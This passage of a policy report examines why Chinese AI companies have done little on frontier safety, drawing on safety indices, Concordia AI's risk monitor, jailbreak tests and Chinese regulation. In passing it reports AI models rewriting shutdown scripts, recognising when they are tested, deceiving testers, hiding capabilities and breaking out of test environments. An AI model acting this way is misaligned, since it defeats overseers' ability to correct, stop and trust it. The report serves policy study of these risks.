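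The two counts are compatible. If a company releases 50 models, many of them small or specialised, and publishes safety results for one, Concordia AI would count it among the companies that publish, while SemiAnalysis would count one model in 50. The low percentage probably exaggerates the problem, since a small translation model hardly needs to be tested for whether it can help someone with pathogens. The figure of nine is more worrying for open-weight models, because results published after launch can't inform the decision to release. Without a similar count of American releases, neither figure shows how far behind the Chinese companies are.

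Tests by CAICT, the state testing institute, could provide another way to compare companies. ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. CAICT has kept most of its detailed results anonymous in the past, so the new round would help only if it named the companies.

### What tests of the models show

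Concordia AI also runs a risk monitor for which it tests models itself, so the results depend less on how much a company publishes. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the first edition, from 2025, which covered models from 15 developers around the world.

The monitor gives each model two composite scores for each area of risk. The Capability Score comes from tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as exploiting software flaws or finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures. The Safety Score comes from tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. A Risk Index then tracks the danger over time.

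Concordia AI pays particular attention to models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose one model scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, and a second scores 75 and 70. The second is not in this group, because the first is more capable and less safe. A third model scoring 70 and 50 would be in the group, because neither of the others is less safe.

In 2025, a company's nationality was a poor predictor of its models' risk. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk, but the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok models rose sharply. For DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical misuse rose and then fell. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall but did notably worse on biology.

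By July 2026, the monitor covered 47 models and had added harmful manipulation to its original four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Labenz reports that closed models, most of them American, were now at or slightly above the 45-degree line on which safety keeps up with capability, while open-weight models, most of them Chinese, tended to be below it. Zhou Bowen's line had no units. The monitor's scores provide them, but a model's position still depends on how Concordia AI scales the scores.

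In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even as safeguards improve if capabilities grow faster. But Concordia AI had launched a new version of its monitor in July, so part of the rise may be due to changes in measurement. The evidence on loss of control is also indirect. In 2025, for example, the monitor used honesty as an early indicator of this risk, but a model can be honest in a test and still be hard to shut down.

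Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas it covered. With its guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points.

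Concordia AI also found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, including in tests of whether it would accept shutdown. The figures for how often it rewrote its shutdown script could therefore be too high or too low.

DeepSeek had no say in how Concordia AI designed, ran or interpreted the tests, could not veto the findings, and agreed the fee in advance. That compares well with the rest of the industry, where the Future of Life Institute described outside reviews as "far from independent" in December 2025. However, Concordia AI tested the model through DeepSeek's servers, so it did not measure what someone could do by retraining the weights.

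Testing the bare weights has the opposite problem, because it can make a company's own service look less safe than it is. In Chinese apps, Labenz sometimes saw an answer start to appear before a separate monitor replaced it with a refusal. Concordia AI says it tests the developer's own service where it can. That is the right way to measure the risk to a Chinese teenager using an app, but measuring the risk from a criminal who runs the model on a rented server requires testing the bare weights.

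### Western companies that ignored the warnings

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are at least as well known in the West as Yao is in China, and have warned about AI just as starkly. Their warnings have nevertheless done little to improve safety practice at xAI and Mistral. The AI Safety Index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The company has published a framework with numerical thresholds, but has no procedure for handling a model that crosses one. Mistral has not published a framework, and its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI laws, but those laws have not produced good safety practice at the company either.

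Even the companies with frameworks have not promised very much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and the median was about 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 per cent. Many of the commitments were so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

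Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since retreated from pledges to pause on their own near a red line, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Anthropic did so in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reviewers for the Index thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisory group, and could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

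The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now favour keeping open the option to slow or halt frontier work, and that the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. But they would stop only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. They have not said what would trigger a pause or end it. Such an agreement would be very hard to reach while most Chinese companies have published no thresholds that anyone could hold them to.

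Governments have imposed some of the firmest stops on AI releases. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. China kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards, according to Labenz. The Chinese delay had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows that the government can delay a release.

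Western scientists have also criticised a company by name. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the centre's own newsletter, *AISN #86*, that more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel and Turing laureates. Anthropic still listed and raised over $81 billion. One day's notice was far too short to stop a listing, so this is weak evidence that such criticism never works. The joint statements that Yao, Zhang and Xue signed address developers in general and do not single out a Chinese company.

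### What is peculiar to China

Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead in safety, and that the rest of the American industry is only slightly ahead of the Chinese one. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, but his view has independent support. Concordia AI's monitor and jailbreak tests by the American nonprofit FAR.AI both rank those two companies first and place Chinese models behind those of other American companies.

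The Index supports Labenz's argument only in part. Its five American companies, counting Google DeepMind, average 1.78, and its three Chinese companies average 0.74. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average drops to 1.33, but more than half of the gap remains. Labenz was talking mainly about how well models resist misuse, while the Index also grades policies and governance, where Google DeepMind and Meta are well ahead of any Chinese company.

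No Chinese company had published a safety framework until December 2026, which is harder to explain away. METR's list of 12 companies with published frameworks includes Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. None of the three is as close to the frontier as DeepSeek or Zhipu, so a company doesn't need to be American or a leader in the field to write one. Mistral, a Western company, also failed to publish a framework, but in China every leading company had failed to do so.

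The heads of Chinese companies also say less about the danger. In September 2026, several leaders of American AI companies renewed their calls to slow frontier development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated approach. The American and Chinese governments both rejected the idea, as Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". No head of a leading Chinese AI company is known to have made a similar appeal. The American calls were conditional, so they committed the companies to little, but they make it easier for employees and journalists to ask why a company is not doing more.

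Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Labenz found much of the work very similar to Western research on deception, self-replication and models that behave differently when they notice a test. But most of the Chinese research groups are at universities, while in the United States some of the best-known work of this kind comes from the companies that build the models. Researchers at those companies can test a model before its release, but a university group in Beijing usually has to wait until the weights are public.

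The weaknesses of Chinese companies also have wider consequences because so many of their best models are open-weight. Labenz thinks this is a blind spot for Chinese officials, who can press cloud providers to remove a dangerous model and could probably find an unregistered operator through its electricity use. Other governments don't have that much control.

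## Why the concern has not become company practice

### Waiting for the government

Nathan Labenz's best guess, in his account for Cognitive Revolution, is that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. Companies deal with the internet regulator every week and sometimes every day, so they rarely have to guess what it wants.

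*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account from Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at Asia Society, found that China's leading developers generally treated safety as a matter of following rules, which they already considered burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from the companies' priorities.

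If this explanation is right, companies can be expected to do well on the risks that rules cover and to do little about the rest. Most of the record fits. Alibaba's model handled ordinary harmful requests better than any other in the AI Safety Index's tests, but answered almost every dangerous virology question. The explanation also accounts for why Alibaba and ByteDance have done no more about catastrophic risk than the start-ups, despite having plenty of money and staff.

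Other cases fit this explanation less well. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised in the Seoul Commitments to publish frameworks, so they can hardly have thought publishing them improper. CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, pointed Chinese companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. Moonshot filtered its training data and DeepSeek wrote a risk policy without any known order to do so.

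Zhipu may have delayed GLM-5.3 on its own initiative or in response to the government. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Five weeks later Zhipu held back the model's weights. Officials may have let the company know they would welcome some caution. But the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models.

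The Index's reviewers agree that companies defer to the government, but think this is a bad strategy. They wrote that it amounts to "complete passivity" for highly advanced AI. They have a good case, because no binding Chinese rule covers frontier risks. A company that waits for one may never test whether its models give dangerous help with pathogens, and outsiders can't test the models before release unless the company gives them access.

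Chinese companies' deference to officials also has some merit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all wrote their own pledges to pause and later weakened them. When Chinese officials held back chatbots for about six months in 2023, no company could rewrite the rule. But this control protects people only from the risks that officials have decided to regulate.

### Who founded and staffs the companies

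People who feared advanced AI helped found the three companies with the best Index grades. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his top risk for the century. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both warned publicly about superhuman AI before they helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly to put more weight on safety. These founders could hire people who shared their worries, pay for safety research and write thresholds into company policy.

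Yao, Zhang and Xue are not known to have that kind of power at any of the five Chinese companies. They can advise, teach and sign statements, but they can't hire a safety team at Alibaba or postpone a Kimi release. None of the five is known to have been founded out of fear of catastrophe, either. Staff pressure is also probably weaker than at American companies, where more than 1,000 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". Only about one in six students surveyed at Tsinghua and Peking University thought AI could threaten human existence.

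But worried founders don't guarantee good safety practice. Musk started xAI in 2023, the same year he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, dismissed fears of extinction, yet Meta published a safety framework and scored higher than xAI and all three Chinese companies. Meta may have been keeping up with its competitors. If so, a few worried founders can affect a whole industry by changing what journalists, investors and staff expect of it.

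Zhipu is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Tang Jie, who runs the company, is at the same university as the scientists and accepts at least part of their argument. If closeness to the scientists were enough, Zhipu should have scored well above Alibaba on the Index, but the scores were 0.88 and 0.87. One could fairly reply that Tang's university colleagues have no vote or budget at Zhipu, but this makes the explanation hard to test in China, where none of the worried scientists has run a leading AI company while warning about catastrophe. Tang's example suggests that a company's safety practice depends less on whether its founder accepts the argument than on what he will give up because of it.

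Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, comes close to being an industry insider who worries about AI risk. According to AI Safety in China, he signed a 2024 declaration that urged global cooperation on AI safety risks, and in February 2026 he joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. But he has directed a laboratory set up by the Zhejiang provincial government since 2023, and his main interests are applying AI and helping more countries build it.

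DeepSeek's policy is further evidence that a company doesn't need to employ any of the scientists to take up their ideas. Its staff could use red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had already written. Someone at DeepSeek must have wanted the policy, but outsiders don't know who.

### Few outside groups to press the companies

Labenz thinks the deepest structural difference is that China lacks the independent nonprofits that work on AI safety in the United States. In the US, a few people with an unpopular idea can persuade one wealthy donor to fund them and work on it for ten years. He thinks almost the whole Western field of AI safety began this way. In China, most of this work is done in universities, where researchers have to consider their ordinary academic careers.

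Western nonprofits put pressure on AI companies. The Future of Life Institute grades them, METR tests their models and tracks their frameworks, and the Center for AI Safety organised a statement against Anthropic by name. A Chinese professor who criticised Alibaba in the same way would probably take a bigger personal risk than these Western critics do, and would gain less professionally than from publishing another paper.

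Labenz asked one professor, who had published a lot on AI safety, whether colleagues compared estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and whether they read *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. The professor answered no to both, called the scenario "too political", and wondered whether Americans really did such things. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that a researcher can work on AI deception or self-replication without being part of a movement that wants companies to change.

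If this explanation is right, Chinese safety research could grow quickly without much effect on companies, which is roughly what happened until 2026. The number of papers in Concordia AI's database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, while the leading companies still had no published frameworks.

Companies can also be expected to change most where an independent group exists, and Concordia AI's work is the best evidence of this. It wrote the open-weight guidance with Zhipu, tested DeepSeek's model, and co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines. The causation might run the other way, since a company that already wants to do more about safety has a reason to seek out Concordia AI. And Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability without any known help from the group.

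Universities are trying to fill some of the gap. In July 2026, Tsinghua's College of AI launched a safety hub. Its speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres for AI safety researchers, as models. They plan to send students abroad and bring in researchers from other countries. The hub could train people who later join company safety teams, but it can't make companies hire them.

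State laboratories have a similar problem. Paul Triolo, who wrote part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models. But he found little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds models and has commercial operations, which could make rivals reluctant to let it examine their models.

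Outside groups are not enough by themselves. Mistral and xAI have both failed the Index, and public criticism from well-funded nonprofits has not led either company to adopt good safety practices.

### Whether the warnings are mainly diplomacy

Some former American officials doubt that Beijing means what it says about AI safety. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. He writes that when the two governments held talks in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls.

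Melanie Hart, a former State Department official quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), similarly thinks that Beijing used those talks primarily "to gather information about the United States". Another Biden-era insider gives a milder account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, saying that Chinese officials were unreceptive to the idea of talks at first but accepted it when they realised that the world expected both powers to lead and that talking had little downside for them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate.

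All of this is about the government, but it would also explain the scientists' warnings if they were part of the same diplomatic effort. In that case, we would expect the scientists to speak mainly to foreigners, make demands of governments rather than companies, and be milder at home.

In April 2026 Yao and Zhang met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others at the Royal Society in London for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), their joint statement called on countries to work together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the hacking methods of states within a year. They were asking governments to act, and on a danger about which Beijing and Washington can agree fairly easily.

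But the scientists' other activities are hard to explain by diplomacy alone. Xue was blunter about companies in *People's Daily* than with Senator Sanders in Washington. Yao, Zhang and Xue asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, an odd demand to make for purely diplomatic reasons. Zhang and Yao also signed warnings in 2023, before the 2024 talks.

They and their colleagues have done technical work that they would not need for diplomacy. Yao has helped present Tsinghua's safety benchmarks, and Zhou's laboratory has published unflattering test results for Chinese models. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang discussed in some detail deception by models and failures that spread from one AI agent to another.

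A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. The scientists put much of their effort into meetings with foreigners, and CnAISDA, the association they helped to build, mainly represents China abroad. This leaves them less time to persuade managers at Chinese AI companies. Even so, the scientists' motives don't explain why those managers did not act on warnings that were already public.

### A distant danger, or a small addition to it

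Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers thought regulating applications was enough and treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. She was describing decision-makers in general, but there is some evidence that people at the companies think similarly.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run such a model on a scale that would threaten China's national security. The United States has enough computing power but already has stronger models.

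Someone could expect superintelligence within a few years and still think that a company in second place adds little to the danger. Tang has a two-year plan for research on superintelligence, so he does not seem to think it is distant. But he has also said that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed at all. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind.

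There is some evidence that company leaders think the danger is distant. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals. Even Zhang Ya-Qin, who is worried, said in his December lecture that truly autonomous general intelligence would take another 15 to 20 years.

The argument about followers implies, more precisely, that companies should become more careful as they catch up, starting with the dangerous capabilities in which they catch up first. This is close to what happened in 2026. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 when its own tests showed that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding security flaws. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model after Kimi K3 became the best open-weight model at hacking, and said that it didn't want to extend the absolute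 limit. DeepSeek built the argument into its policy, which sets stricter conditions for a model that has caught up with the best open or closed ones.

Naver, G42 and Cohere published safety frameworks from further behind the frontier than Zhipu or DeepSeek, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies haven't acted on the concern because they are behind. Being behind might be a reason to do fewer tests, but a company can still say in advance what it would do if it caught up. Moonshot released K3's weights when no open-weight model was known to be better at hacking, so it did not become careful as soon as it took the lead.

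The Zhipu engineer's reasoning also overlooks that running a model for one criminal group takes far less computing power than running it for millions of customers. A group that wanted help with a pathogen might need answers to a few hundred questions, which it could get from a rented server. The engineer was also talking about threats to China, but people in any country can download the weights.

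Price competition and scarce computing power probably reinforce these habits. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese rivals invested less than $40 billion, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite. Chinese users also pay little for text models, which leaves companies little to spend on tests that customers don't ask for. Several people told Graylin that companies short of chips were more likely to cut corners on safety, and that the US government would loosen its export controls if it really cared about safety, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. A shortage of chips could explain why companies run few dangerous-capability tests, but a safety framework mostly takes staff time, and ByteDance found more than 1,000 people to help evaluate data for a video model.

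### From the scientists through the state

If companies take their lead from the government, the scientists' best chance of changing company practice may be to persuade officials. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the DigiChina forum that President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised it as a risk of future technologies in general. In July he also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

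Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Lu is more cautious, noting that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models. A speech by Xi sets priorities for officials without specifying which tests engineers should run. Asia Society similarly argues that in talks between China and the United States, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds.

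Two months later, the standards committee TC260 went into more detail in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which research institutes and companies helped write under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework says that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether it will develop beyond their ability to foresee and control it. This is very close to Xue's worry about a cycle without human engineers.

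The risks they list include models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide what they can do and refuse users' instructions. They cite industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems. They also acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that nobody can then repair every copy.

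TC260 has shown more concern about catastrophic risks with each edition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second edition discussed them in more depth than the first. The third calls for China to study agreed principles for dealing with them. This stops short of setting a threshold, and the same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation the top priority.

Scientists probably had some influence on these texts. Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and a researcher from his laboratory explained the second edition on the regulator's website. But officials had other reasons to pay attention in 2026, including better Chinese models and the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. After the second edition, Geopolitechs judged that many academic debates about AI governance had little effect on policy.

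The framework is advice, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law. It could still lead to binding rules, though slowly. TC260 published its first framework in 2024 and a plan for the standards needed to carry it out in January 2025. Officials then have to draft each standard, and can make some of them mandatory. As of April 2026, TC260 had not updated the plan to match the September 2025 framework, according to AI Safety in China. It could therefore take years for a binding rule to cover a danger that appears in the third edition.

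Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026 that the regulator had also warned about loss of control and the biological risks of AI. The mention of biological risks matters because China's main generative AI standard leaves pathogens off its list of risks. But the warning does not require companies to test for these dangers.

### What the state's testers look for

Officials can take a catastrophic risk seriously and still give it less priority than more likely harms. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT, the institute that tests models for the state, ranked risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI, CAICT gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because, though extremely severe, it was unlikely in the near future. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they were much more likely, though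 less severe.

This way of ranking works well for ordinary risks, where officials can learn from early failures, but badly for a danger that might be irreversible the first time it occurs. By the time such an event looks likely, it may be too late to develop the tests. CAICT partly recognised this problem, since it also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

CAICT has changed what it tests for more than once. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether a model sought power or had an "inclination for anti-humanity", among other things. The first update of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, where a model makes things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In February 2026 CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields.

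However, CAICT's schedule for the first half of 2026 included only some of these subjects, and AI Safety in China could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. Because the tests are voluntary and the results usually anonymous, a company can skip them, or do badly without its customers finding out.

The state acts much faster when harm is visible. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, spread rapidly in China early in 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and the national cyber-emergency team and the Ministry of State Security followed in March. TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed a voluntary pledge on agent safety in early February. The government went further on AI companions, with binding rules that include a ban on AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans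 AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

### Draft laws and export limits

Chinese legal scholars have proposed duties much closer to what Yao, Zhang and Xue asked for. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has been writing a model AI law since 2023. An outline of its fourth version would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess extreme risks, and to take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control. The same duties would apply to AI agents.

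Zhou Hui, who leads the group, also wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. He calls this a "safety valve" and wants strict conditions for using it. The government could then stop a dangerous training run inside a company as well as a release. But Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law, Concordia AI reports.

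Other scholars have focused on open weights. Huang Li proposes a list of models that companies could not publish, including any whose weights would help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. At a roundtable convened by a court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers, with simple registration for basic models, security reviews for frontier ones, and little or no open release for the most sensitive. Cheung and Wang see growing support for something like this. They also point out that the model law is independent research that neither the legislature nor the State Council commissioned. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but by 2025 legislators were in no hurry to pass one, according to AI Safety in China.

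The government's plans for export controls have more legal weight. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science published a draft list that would add 23 AI technologies to those whose export China prohibits or restricts. The draft would cover models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not access to models through a company's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

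The draft export controls are mainly meant to keep valuable technology in China. For example, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. If officials applied the list to a model with dangerous hacking skills, foreign criminals could find it harder to get the model's weights. But a model would not fall under these prohibitions simply because it could help someone make a pathogen. Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

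Few of these measures place any duty on companies, and none yet makes them test for catastrophic risk:

| Measure | What it covers | Legal force for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Loss of control; need for laws, monitoring and emergency response | None directly; guides officials |
| TC260's framework 3.0, September 2026 | Self-improvement, deception, resistance to shutdown, catastrophic risk | Advisory |
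| Regulator's warning, September 2026 | Loss of control and biological risk | Advisory |
| CAICT's benchmark, February 2026 | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse | Voluntary tests |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | AI development and safety in general | Part of a binding law, but adds no new requirements |
| Scholars' draft AI laws | Duties to prevent catastrophe; power to suspend AI systems | None; proposals only |
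| Draft export list, October 2026 | Outflow of sensitive AI technology | Would bind if adopted |
| Planned standard for AI agents | Human intervention, monitoring, emergency shutdown | Would bind if adopted |

The planned standard for agents is the most promising of these for preventing loss of control, because a company would have to show that people can stop its agents. It wouldn't deal with biological weapons. Because it covers applications, it also might not apply to an agent that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

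### How the explanations rank

The evidence best supports the view that companies leave standards to the government. Labenz, Graylin and the Index's reviewers reached this view separately, and it explains both what Chinese companies do well and what they neglect. It also explains why extensive official talk has had little effect, since almost none of it has yet become a requirement. Its main weakness is that it does not predict the steps that Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek took in the second half of 2026.

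The belief that followers add little risk is a close second as an explanation, because it does predict those steps, including their timing and their focus on hacking. There is less direct evidence for it, mainly one engineer's remarks, the wording of Moonshot's announcement and the levels in DeepSeek's policy. The related claim that company leaders think catastrophe is distant has less support. It may be true of many of them, but Tang's letter suggests it isn't true of all.

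The shortage of independent groups ranks third among the reasons. Concordia AI's part in the work of Zhipu and DeepSeek is good evidence that such a group can help a company that wants to work on safety, but it is less clear that having more of these groups would persuade companies that don't.

The scientists' lack of power inside companies probably matters too, but the examples of xAI, Meta and Zhipu show that it predicts a company's behaviour poorly. Diplomacy is the weakest explanation. It may well describe how the Chinese government has used some safety talks, but it doesn't fit the scientists' own record well and hardly explains what the companies do.

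Two developments could change this ranking of explanations. If Beijing made tests for biological and loss-of-control risks compulsory and companies still avoided them, deference to the government could no longer be the main explanation. If a Chinese company's model matched the best closed models in biology and the company released the weights without extra checks, the argument about followers would look more like an excuse.
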